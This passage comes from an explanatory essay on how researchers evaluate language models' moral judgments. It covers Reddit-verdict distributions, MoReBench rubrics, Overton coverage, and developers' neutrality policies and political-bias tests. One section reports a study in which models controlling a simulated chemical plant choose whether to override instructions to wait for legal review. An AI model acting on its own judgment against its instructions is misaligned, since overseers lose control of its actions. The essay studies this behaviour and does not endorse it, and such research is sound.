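If 20 of 32 commenters find the behaviour acceptable and the model gives that answer all 32 times, the gap between the two shares is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. Russo and colleagues tested ten models and pooled their answers into a panel. They also prompted models to answer as Reddit users of a particular age and gender, or as users with a profile inferred from commenters' other activity on the site.

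| Source of the answers | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Panel of ten models | 0.22 |
| Three OpenAI models (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini) | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Models answering as Reddit users | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| Three Claude models | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DBRX models | 0.31 to 0.34 |

Overall, the best single models did about as well as two simple programs would. The dataset has almost the same number of dilemmas at each level of consensus, from evenly split to unanimous, so a program that tossed a coin would have an average gap of about 0.25. It would be nearly right on the most divided dilemmas and off by about 0.45 on the clearest ones. A program that always gave the majority's answer would also average about 0.25, with its largest errors on the most divided dilemmas.

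The results for each level of consensus show which of the two programs the models resembled. The models came close to the commenters when at least 90% of commenters agreed, but on the most divided dilemmas the gap rose to about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for the GPT models. If commenters split evenly, a gap of 0.34 means that the model gave one of the two answers 84% of the time. Russo and colleagues say in their 2025 preprint that this answer was usually "acceptable". It is unclear whether the forum leans the same way, because the preprint reports that 63% of comments sided with the poster and 27% against, and the published version swaps the two figures.

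Models also gave a narrower range of reasons than commenters did. Russo and colleagues used software to extract 3,783 value expressions from the human and model explanations, and grouped them into 60 values with the help of five annotators. Models and commenters shared nine of their ten most common values. But the top ten made up 81.6% of all the values models mentioned, compared with 35.2% for commenters. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the commenters'.

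Part of this difference may come from the task. The prompt asked for a "concise explanation", whereas commenters could write whatever they liked. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked newer models to list what a good analysis of a moral dilemma should mention. In the 100 cases they examined most closely, the models' lists contained over twice as many unique considerations as lists by human experts. So a model may know many more moral considerations than it mentions when asked to justify a verdict briefly.

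### Steering models towards the human distribution

Russo and colleagues also tried to close the gap, using a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. It changes the prompt and leaves the model itself alone:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in the commenters' reasons. This gives a set of overall frequencies, G₀.
2. For each topic, such as money or family, derive a separate mix of values, Gₜ ~ Dirichlet(αG₀). A Dirichlet distribution produces sets of proportions that add up to 1, here centred on G₀. A larger α keeps each topic closer to the overall frequencies, and the researchers settled on α = 10.
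3. For every reply needed, draw a random profile from the topic's mix. One profile might give most weight to honesty, and the next to loyalty and privacy.
4. Put the profile in the prompt and tell the model to judge the dilemma by those values.

The average gap fell from 22 percentage points for the panel to 8 with the profiles, a reported improvement of 64.3%, even though the profiles don't show how commenters judged a particular dilemma. On low-consensus dilemmas, it fell from 31 points to 5. The share of the models' top ten values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. Profiles based on the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, a popular framework in psychology, brought no improvement.

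Random profiles do more than make the answers more random. A coin toss would also come within about 5 points on the most divided dilemmas, but it would do very badly on the clear ones, and a method that did so could not have an average gap of only 8 points. On 300 dilemmas that the researchers had not used to build the list of values, the gap fell from 24 points to 11. This gain is smaller but still large, which suggests that much of the method's success carries over to new stories from the same forum.

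### How far the result generalises

Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their commenters are people who like discussing private conflicts in public, in English, and that the judgments probably reflect Anglo-American norms. The human distribution in their study shows the opinions of a self-selected forum, and a model could reasonably differ from it.

The models are also old. The newest of the ten came out in early 2025, and there seems to be no published rerun of the same dilemmas on the models of late 2026. Related studies suggest that the pattern isn't limited to Reddit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Takemoto (2024) on the Moral Machine, a large international survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Larger models mostly agreed with people's overall preferences, but their answers were almost deterministic where people's were more graded. *Differences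 in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a nationally representative sample of US adults, which avoids self-selection. Across all the major providers, more capable models differed more from the human baseline, though the study relies on a single human sample.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also gives some reason for caution about the size of the gap. It covers ten frontier models and 18 dilemmas. When the models rated an act on a graded scale, their answers were fairly stable, with a spread of 0.10 to 0.21. When they had to answer yes or no, the spread reached 0.9. Russo and colleagues also forced a choice between two verdicts, so the models could not rate a case as finely balanced. Reddit users could answer that everyone or no one was at fault, although the researchers discarded those replies.

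### The user who asks only once

Most users ask a chatbot a question only once. If the chatbot's answers matched the care-home poll perfectly, 30% of these users would hear that the move is unacceptable, with no hint that most people disagree. Two siblings who asked separately would get opposite answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Each might then cite the chatbot against the other. Russo and colleagues concede in their preprint that a single reply may limit a user's exposure to other perspectives.

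One reply to this objection is that the chatbot could describe the spread to every user, saying that about 70% of adults in a poll found such a move acceptable and 30% did not, and then explain both positions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each reasonable answer has to correct false balance, but they noted in 2024 that models struggled to do this.

The published version of Russo and colleagues' study tests something similar. They combined several value profiles into one explanation that covered a range of views, without percentages, and showed it to 100 people beside an ordinary explanation for each of five dilemmas. Participants rated the combined version as more pluralistic (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale) and about equally clear and useful. They preferred it in 51.6% of comparisons. The researchers report this preference as statistically significant,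 but if each of the 500 comparisons counts as one vote, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about half the time. The study therefore provides little evidence that users wanted the extra perspectives, although they noticed them.

Stating the shares can also change what people think. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, had 2,159 people judge dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, then showed some of them what percentage of its users agreed and disagreed with them, without giving arguments for either side. People who saw the percentages changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of judgments, compared with 5.3% for people who did not see them. Increases in confidence were also more common among people who saw the percentages.

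Participants' opinions weakened more often when more of the forum's users disagreed with them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to report the percentages to protect minority views, because the people most likely to waver are those who learn that they are outnumbered. They may be right to waver, if other people's disagreement is evidence that they are mistaken. Either way, a chatbot that reports percentages to millions of people may change their opinions. The finding also complicates the use of Reddit as a standard, since commenters can often see earlier verdicts before giving their own.

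### Simulating a population and advising a person

The main use Sorensen and colleagues give for distributional pluralism is simulation, such as trying out a survey on a model before paying real people to answer it. They add that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. The objection about single replies does not apply to simulation, because the researcher wants the whole set of answers.

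Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives the example of a voter who wants to know how Californians might vote on a ballot measure. Jo trained a small model to match human answers to 1,506 Pew survey questions, holding some questions back for testing. On the held-out questions, training reduced the average distance between the model's answers and the human ones from 0.22 to 0.13. However, a version trained on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its creative abilities.

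Someone deciding whether to move a parent into a care home needs help weighing safety against independence, which matching the frequencies of human views doesn't provide. It would also be strange for an adviser to choose a recommendation by lottery. Wu and Bodhwani likewise separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. Russo and colleagues nevertheless treat advice as a matter of matching distributions, and the objection to doing so seems right.

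Their best defence is that an adviser still needs to know where people disagree. They suggest that people depend on moral advice most when the right answer is unclear, since most of us already know that it is wrong to steal candy from a toddler. If a model presents a question that divides people 55% to 45% as settled, it will give false confidence to those who most need to hear that others disagree. But repeated verdicts test only indirectly whether a model can identify such disagreement. A researcher can instead ask the model to estimate the share of people who hold each view, as Grief-Albert and colleagues did with economic questions. A model can do this accurately without giving different advice to different users.

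## The case for accepting any reasonable answer and grading the reasons

When someone asks a wise friend about the care home, "move her" and "don't move her" could both be good advice. It matters more whether the friend noticed the important facts and gave sensible reasons, and the person probably won't check the answer against a poll. Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to judge language models in much the same way. Those who compare a model's answers with an answer key or the distribution of human answers are grading its verdicts, and on this view they should usually grade its reasoning instead.

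Their argument starts from John Rawls, a political philosopher who argued in the 1990s that reasonable people may disagree about moral questions. Snoswell and colleagues think this holds for most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. A researcher then has no correct answer to score against, and can't get one by adding up many people's judgments, since the combined judgments may be inconsistent. Yet people who disagree still have to live together. In a pluralistic society they don't expect each other to hold a particular set of views, only to be reasonable, and Snoswell and colleagues would expect the same of a model. They give four marks of a reasonable agent:

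- Its verdicts fall within an acceptable range. It may favour the care home or oppose it, but it doesn't suggest leaving the parent at a bus station.
- It can justify its verdicts with adequate reasons.
- It is consistent across morally similar cases. If a father's refusal settles the matter, so does a mother's in the same condition.
- Its mistakes are reasonable ones. Misjudging how far the dementia has progressed from a vague description is forgivable, and forgetting that the parent objected is not.

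People can cooperate with an agent that has these traits even when they think it is wrong, because they can predict how it will respond to reasons and take precautions against the mistakes it tends to make.

Snoswell and colleagues put particular weight on a model's justification, but only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced its verdict. None of the 69 papers they reviewed checked this. They also call the first mark "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with their own count of 10 papers that judge whether verdicts are reasonable.

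They also object to the test cases. Nearly every test gives the model a short story in which the writer has already picked out the morally relevant facts, which they compare to doing 99% of the work for the model. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) supports this objection. Models beat non-experts on standard stories, but several did worse than people when the relevant facts were buried in detail, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by MINT Lab, the group to which Kilov, Snoswell and Lazar belong.

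### Performance and competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Haas, Bridgers and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, makes a related argument. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, the paper's central distinction is between producing morally appropriate outputs (moral performance) and producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (moral competence). A student who has memorised the answers can perform well in an exam without being competent, and so can a language model, because its training data includes most published exams.

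The first of three challenges that Haas and colleagues describe in testing competence is the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. They recommend new questions that can't have been in the model's training data, designed to make the expected answer hard to guess, and repeated in different wordings and formats. The second challenge is that many features of a situation can matter at once. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A good test would vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that the verdict changes only when it should.

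The third challenge is pluralism. Norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, and careful question design can't remove that variation. Haas and colleagues suggest that the field may eventually need a global initiative to develop culturally specific evaluations. That seems right, but a verdict could then count as reasonable in one country's test and unreasonable in another's.

Consistency is the easiest of these demands to test, because it needs no answer key. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine models control of simulated systems in three dilemmas. In one, a model that monitors a chemical plant detects a leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause harm. The researchers wrote each dilemma in five wordings and at five levels of severity, and ran each of the 25 combinations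 100 times. Either choice was acceptable, but rewording a dilemma shouldn't change the choice, and increasing the severity should shift it in only one direction.

No model behaved coherently in all three dilemmas. In the worst case, rewording alone shifted the rate at which a model took the action by 99 percentage points. Libert and colleagues accept that consistency is only a minimum requirement, since a model that always made a terrible choice would be perfectly consistent. They also give lower scores to models whose choices split near 50–50, so a model that faithfully reproduced the views of an evenly divided public would do badly.

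### Turning reasons into a score: MoReBench

Testing whether reasons are adequate is harder. The most ambitious attempt is *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,000 dilemmas. The model's task is to advise a person in 59% of them and to act on its own in the other 41%. Each dilemma has a rubric instead of a correct verdict. The rubric lists at least 20 criteria for what good reasoning about the case should include or avoid, and there are 23,018 criteria in total.

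Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy, 64% of whom had a doctorate, wrote the rubrics. Each criterion had to be objective, specific to the case and limited to a single point. Its writer gave it a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), and a second expert reviewed the rubric. A response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and avoids every negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse.

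Suppose the care-home rubric had only three criteria: the response takes the parent's objection seriously (+3), it considers help at home (+2), and it recommends tricking the parent into moving (−3). A response that takes the objection seriously, omits home help and avoids recommending trickery satisfies criteria worth 6 of the 8 points, or 75%. It gets the same score whether it supports or opposes the move.

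An automated judge, the open model GPT-oss-120b, checks whether a response meets each criterion. Compared with human experts' judgments, it scored at least 76 out of 100 on F1, a standard accuracy measure. GPT-5 scored 77 but cost about 80 times as much. The main results concern the models' "thinking traces", the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. Some commercial models provided only a summary of that text.

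| Dimension | What its criteria check | Share of all criteria | Average share satisfied by 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Does the model notice the relevant considerations? | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Clear process | Is the reasoning explicit and well supported? | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Logical process | Does it explain how the considerations bear on each other? | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | Does it clarify the options and what would follow from them? | 16.1% | 50.1% |
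| Harmless outcome | Does it avoid illegal or harmful advice? | 7.9% | 81.1% |

*MoReBench*, a summary published by the company Scale AI (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), illustrates the weakness in logic with a case about an AI chess tutor. Students rely on the tutor so much that they have stopped thinking for themselves, but cutting back its help could hurt them in a coming tournament. GPT-5-mini stated this trade-off and based its answer on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the harm to learning but dropped the concern about the tournament in its conclusion.

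Handoko and colleagues conclude that models have learned to avoid harm without learning to reason well. The gap between 81% and 48% is weaker evidence for this than it appears to be. A response meets a negative criterion by leaving something out, so an empty response would meet all of them. Many of the harmlessness criteria are probably negative, which would give models a large advantage on harmlessness from the start.

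Surprisingly, the largest model in a family often scored below the smaller ones, and scores had almost no correlation with results on mathematics, coding or general reasoning tests. Chiu and colleagues suspect that small models write out more of their steps, which gives the judge more to credit. They therefore also report a score that penalises length, by which the largest model came first in four of the five families they compared.

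Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* that a checklist can reward a model for mentioning a consideration without using it, and that the length penalty encourages brief responses that hide the reasoning. *Notes on MoReBench* points out that the rubrics separate bad reasoning from good but have trouble separating medium from high quality.

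### The reanalysis by Zhu and Lazar

Zhu and Lazar noticed that the philosophers and the models had done different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis should mention, while the models wrote an analysis, which nobody expects to mention everything. So they also asked models to write rubrics, and had the same judge check how much of each human rubric appeared in the model's rubric.

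On a sample of 100 cases, rubrics written by three frontier models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the human criteria by weight, but the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72. Rubrics written by four much smaller models captured nearly as much (81.2% to 86.2%), although those models' ordinary answers scored below 60.

Zhu and Lazar then turned to the human rubrics. Under the *MoReBench* instructions, a criterion should describe what most good responses would include, and shouldn't depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public cases against that rule and proposed new wording for those that broke it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. The revision changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. When the judge graded the same responses against the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

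The scores don't suggest that the two editing models rewrote the test in their own favour. GPT-5.4 gained 19.6 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 17.3, while every other model gained between 16.8 and 20.8. A more serious worry is that the new test is too easy. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models can organise moral considerations well. It could equally mean that the rewritten criteria are so general that almost any competent paragraph meets them. Chiu and colleagues had experts write deliberately poor answers to 30 of the cases, and grading those against the new rubrics would help decide between the two explanations.

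Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas. They concede that rubrics can't test whether a recommendation follows logically from the preceding reasons, which is a large part of what people mean by good reasoning.

### A gold standard for reasons

The models' responses were the same in both scorings, so the 18-point difference came entirely from the wording of the criteria. *MoReBench* has no gold label for the verdict, but it has 20 or more for the reasons, and each depends on what a particular philosopher thought essential and how they phrased it. Libert and colleagues raise a similar objection to *Discerning What Matters*, which scores models against a baseline of professional ethicists. They think this baseline is still a human ground truth, and so doesn't suit a world in which people's values differ.

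*Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment* compares methods for training models with rewards based on *MoReBench* rubrics. Methods that aimed only to maximise the score did as well as or better than one meant to preserve a variety of good answers. This may be because the rubrics favour a fairly narrow kind of answer, even though they allow either verdict.

A gold standard for reasons is still easier to defend than one for verdicts. People who disagree about the care home can mostly agree that the parent's safety and wishes both matter. Chiu and colleagues tested this by having two groups of experts write good answers to the same 30 cases, arguing for opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that was not statistically significant. A modest bias could go undetected in 30 cases, but there was no sign of a large one. The experts' good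 answers also fell well short of full marks, so a model that does the same isn't necessarily a poor reasoner.

People don't always agree on which reasons are relevant, though. Someone who thinks that the parent's refusal settles the matter may regard the family's exhaustion as irrelevant. Under a rubric that gives points for weighing the exhaustion, that person loses points for holding a moral view.

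Kierans and colleagues would respond by judging each answer against a particular moral theory. They want *more* expert ground truth, including datasets that set out what each theory implies and how it applies. A grader could then check whether a verdict follows from, say, Kant's principles without deciding whether Kant was right. *MoReBench* includes a small test of this kind, with 150 cases and five theories. Models averaged 65.9 when told to reason as Kantians and 64.8 as utilitarians, but 58.0 for virtue ethics and 56.7 for contractarianism, which derives morality from agreements between self-interested people. This is a good test of steerable pluralism, but it is less useful for evaluating a chatbot whose user hasn't chosen a theory, and presumably almost no users have.

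### Counting the viewpoints in an answer

Overton pluralism is a stricter standard, and Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turn it into a number. Coverage is the fraction of the viewpoints in the window W(x) that a response represents:

Coverage(M, x) = (viewpoints in W(x) that the response of model M represents) / (all viewpoints in W(x))

A model's score is its average coverage across all the questions. The design's most attractive feature is that the people who hold a viewpoint decide whether the response represents it.

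The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity and balanced by political party. They used 60 questions, 15 on politics and 45 on subjects such as work, family and religion. Each participant took three questions, and for each one:

1. wrote a short statement of their own view;
2. read the answers of eight models and rated how well each represented that view, from 1 to 5;
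3. voted on at least 10 statements by other participants.

An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if that group rates it at least 4 on average.

Respondents held six viewpoints on whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights. If a response represents only the 61% who want stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position, its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. The researchers also weight each viewpoint by its number of supporters, which gives 0.66.

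The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 0.35 and 0.42, and only the lowest, Gemma 3 27B, differed significantly from the average. Taking the best response to each viewpoint from all eight models would cover only 0.69. On the weighted score, a response that always satisfied only the largest group would get 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, at 0.530. Evidently, models often fail to satisfy even the most popular viewpoint.

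These figures are less reliable than the size of the study suggests. With 1,208 people answering three questions each, about 60 people answered each question. The political questions produced 9.6 viewpoints on average, or roughly six people per viewpoint. The 5% with a mixed position on guns are about three people, so one person's rating could decide whether a response counts as covering their view.

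The human study is much better evidence than the automated version that Poole-Dayan and colleagues also offer, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts the ratings. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but they calculated it by replacing the human ratings of one model at a time with predictions and keeping the human ratings of the other seven. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores alone, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, largely because Gemini put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people put it seventh.

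Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, measure coverage differently. They split real online responses into separate claims and check how many of those claims a model includes. They find that models cover fewer perspectives when users reveal their beliefs. A test that leaves out users' beliefs may therefore overstate how many views users hear in practice.

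### Who sets the bounds of the reasonable?

The tests above differ in who decides which views are reasonable. In *MoReBench*, philosophers decide, 83% of whom were from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. In the Overton benchmark, the participants decide, since any group that the algorithm finds counts as a viewpoint. For chatbots in use, the developers largely decide. *POW* (2025) maps the range of political positions that models will express and finds that it differs between providers. Most of the models seemed unable or unwilling to express the positions of the authoritarian left or the liberal right.

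If a developer uses a model to judge which answers are reasonable, the model's own opinions may narrow the range it accepts. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), models gave balanced answers to questions without a consensus, but took definite sides when they judged other answers. For example, they favoured vegetarianism, and they favoured watching sports on television over attending in person.

The critic's conclusion is that "reasonable" is just another answer key, since a verdict outside the bounds is wrong whatever reasons accompany it.

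Supporters can reply that setting bounds on reasonable answers requires much less agreement than choosing a single correct one. Nearly all of the 700 people who accept the care-home move and the 300 who reject it would rule out drugging the parent and moving them in their sleep. This reply works for questions like that one but is weaker when people dispute the bounds themselves, as they do over whether parents may smack their children. Some countries ban smacking and others allow it.

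Another reply is to define reasonableness by something other than popularity. Sorensen and colleagues' definition already does this in part, since suggestive evidence can make an unpopular view reasonable. Rawls's own idea was stricter. He thought reasonable people are willing to offer others fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them, which would exclude contempt for a minority however many people shared it. But Snoswell and colleagues say that their notion is broader than his and that he applied his specifically to politics, so it is unclear how far his idea could settle a quarrel about a wedding or a sick parent.

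The objection seems correct, since this approach does contain an answer key, but the key is much shorter and people are less likely to dispute what is on it. Developers could reduce the problem further by publishing the bounds they use, so users at least know which views a model won't defend.

### False balance

A model that presents every reasonable view may also mislead people through false balance, which means giving two positions equal standing when one has far more support or far better evidence. If a response on gun control gives one paragraph to each of the six viewpoints, a reader could easily conclude that opinion is evenly spread, even though 61% of the participants were in one group.

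The coverage score encourages this, because it counts a view held by three people as much as one held by 37. Poole-Dayan and colleagues introduced the weighted score partly so that leaving out a very rare view would lower the score only slightly. But the weighted score doesn't penalise a response for exaggerating rare views. A response that represents all six viewpoints gets 1.0 on both scores, whether it describes the largest group as a majority or as one opinion among six.

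A model could state how much support each view has, although this may move people towards the majority, as Chen and colleagues found with Reddit verdicts. It could also give its view of which arguments are stronger, as a good adviser usually does. *MoReBench* gives some credit for this. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 met only 32% and 39% of the criteria for helpfulness. When Chiu and colleagues read the traces, they often found a detached survey of considerations followed by a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps.

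The objection is much weaker against Snoswell and colleagues, because they don't require a response to cover every view. A model that argues for the care home, gives its reasons and admits what counts against them is reasonable by their standard and creates no false balance. But it could still argue the same way with every user and narrow the range of opinion while keeping all four marks.

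## The case for expressing uncertainty or staying neutral

A chatbot can avoid pushing all its users towards the same view by not giving an opinion. Developers ask their models to do this on some questions, and a benchmark could reward it. But a model can withhold a verdict for very different reasons, and a careless scorer will record all these responses as the same answer.

### Four answers that sound alike

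Suppose someone asks whether it is morally acceptable for a doctor to help a terminally ill patient die, if the patient requests it.

| Answer | How a model might word it | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| I am unsure what is right | "The patient's right to choose seems important to me, but I can't rule out that helping someone die is wrong in itself." | Strong arguments on both sides that the model has weighed and can't resolve |
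| People disagree about this | "In a 2026 poll, 49% of Americans called doctor-assisted suicide morally acceptable and 45% called it wrong." | A survey, or other evidence of what people think |
| It depends on the details | "It's acceptable if the request is voluntary and settled. It isn't if relatives are pressing the patient." | Facts missing from the question that would change the verdict |
| I will not take a side | "I'd rather not give an opinion on this, but I can set out the arguments." | A reason for someone in the model's position to stay out of it, such as its influence on millions of users |

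These answers are independent of each other. Someone can know that the public is split almost evenly and still be certain that one side is right. Someone can also be unsure about a question on which almost everyone else agrees. Answering "it depends" means giving a verdict for each version of the case. Neutrality is compatible with any degree of confidence. For example, a judge who never discusses politics in public presumably still has political views and votes on them.

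Each answer also needs a different check. A researcher can compare a claim about public disagreement with a poll. To check an answer that the verdict depends on whether the request is voluntary, the researcher can change that detail and see whether the verdict changes. A claim of uncertainty is harder to check. A model that picks "acceptable" 100 times out of 100 when it has to choose doesn't look unsure, but a slight preference could produce the same result. Developers test neutrality by checking whether the model treats both sides alike.

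### What developers say they want

Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the current version of its "constitution" for the model in January 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* explains that the company uses the document at several stages of training. The main authors, Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, ask for different behaviour on different kinds of question:

- On political and social topics, Claude should by default give balanced information and generally avoid unsolicited opinions, like most professionals who deal with the public. It should try to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking.
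- On matters of fact, it should stay accurate even when the topic is politically sensitive.
- On hard moral dilemmas, it should share its "genuine assessments". Giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy is "epistemic cowardice", which the authors count as a breach of honesty.
- A few actions, such as helping someone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, are out of bounds whatever the arguments.

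Euthanasia is both a political topic and a hard moral dilemma, so two of these rules apply to it. The constitution partly resolves the conflict between them by allowing Claude to withhold an opinion without being dishonest. Claude can therefore say "I'd rather not give an opinion", but if it has a definite view, it shouldn't use "This is a complex issue with many aspects" to avoid stating it. The rule about politics covers only *unsolicited* opinions, so it is less clear what Claude should do when a user asks for its view directly.

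Anthropic's training has gone further than this. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits the company has trained its models to have since early 2024. One is to discuss perspectives on controversial topics, such as abortion rights, "without expressing personal opinions or taking sides". Anthropic revises the traits regularly, so the list may have changed since the new constitution came out.

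The constitution gives separate reasons for neutrality and for uncertainty. Askell and Carlsmith justify neutrality mainly by Claude's reach. They worry that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and could make opinions more alike. They also want people across the political spectrum to trust Claude. They justify uncertainty by treating ethics as an open field of inquiry, like unsolved problems in mathematics, and they want Claude's confidence to match the strength of the arguments. If moral philosophers settled the question of euthanasia, Claude would no longer have this reason to be uncertain about it, but its influence would still be a reason to stay neutral.

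In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out its aims, OpenAI asked its models to help users make their own decisions and not to steer them with an agenda. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the default rule, which is to represent significant viewpoints from reliable sources fairly, "without imposing an editorial stance". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that users could override this rule and that expressing uncertainty was a separate rule.

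OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, two of which, honesty and human agency, bear on neutrality. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes honesty as including truthfulness about what the model is uncertain about, and human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with an earlier version and found them "philosophically and practically similar", so the default of objectivity probably still applies.

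### How developers test for even-handedness

Both companies published tests of political bias in late 2025. The evaluation in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts. They cover 100 topics, taken from US party platforms and cultural debates, and each topic has five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version from each side. A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each reply from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five kinds of bias:

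- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that;
- declining to engage without a valid reason.

The worst scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models were close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts. Emotionally charged prompts produced moderate bias, and charged liberal prompts had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. Bias most often appeared as personal opinions, uneven coverage or amplified emotion, and seldom as refusals.

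OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. The estimate covers replies on every subject, including recipes and code, so it doesn't measure how often bias appears in conversations about politics.

Anthropic's test gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as an essay in favour of legalising euthanasia and one against it. The set has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks that range from formal essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on whether the model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

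| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for even-handedness, at 97%, and GPT-5 scored 89%.

The first two columns measure different things. Grok 4 acknowledged opposing views only slightly more often than Llama 4, but it was much more even-handed. A model can score high on even-handedness by writing equally one-sided essays for opposing positions. That is reasonable when users ask for one-sided essays, but it makes the model neutral across users and not necessarily within a conversation.

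Anthropic acknowledges limits in the test, which mostly covers US politics and checks only one reply to one short prompt. Claude, Grok and Llama also ran with their usual system prompts (standing instructions a model reads before each conversation), while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Claude's system prompt at the time told it to be politically even-handed, in much the same terms as the test. This setup seems a fair way to test the Claude that the public uses, but a poor way to compare companies.

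Using a model as the grader is probably a smaller problem. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness in 92% of cases, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other in 85%. But all the graders applied Anthropic's definition of even-handedness, so their agreement doesn't show that the definition is good.

An outside test, *SpecEval* (2025), used 2,360 prompts to check whether 16 models follow their developers' published policies. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions and worse at avoiding political manipulation.

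None of these evaluations checks whether a model that claims to be unsure really is unsure. OpenAI's might discourage honest uncertainty, because its grader penalises a model for presenting a political opinion as its own, which a model would be doing if it said "I lean slightly towards allowing it, but I'm not confident".

### Do models hesitate where people do?

Research on indecision comes closer to measuring uncertainty. In an early example, Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models the MoralChoice survey (*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, 2023). It has 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Most models chose the commonsense action in the obvious cases, and most expressed uncertainty in the ambiguous ones. A few had clear preferences even in ambiguous cases, and the commercial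 models among them tended to agree with each other.

However, a model counted as uncertain in that study if its choices were split when the researchers varied the wording and repeated the question, even if it never said it was unsure. A model's choices can split because it favors neither option or because it reacts to irrelevant changes in wording. Scherrer and colleagues found that such changes explained some of the uncertainty in the obvious cases.

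*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave models an explicit way to avoid choosing. Two patients need the only available kidney, and the respondent is told each patient's age, number of dependent children and daily drinks before diagnosis. In nine of the 14 scenarios, the patients differ in only one respect. The other five involve trade-offs, such as a 90-year-old who doesn't drink against a 32-year-old who had two drinks a day. Human participants had answered the same questions in an earlier study, and the researchers asked each model the whole series 60 times.

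When they had only two options, people chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time. The models departed from their own usual choice less often, from 0.2% of replies (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). These figures measure disagreement rather than hesitation, since the people who chose the less popular patient may have been quite sure.

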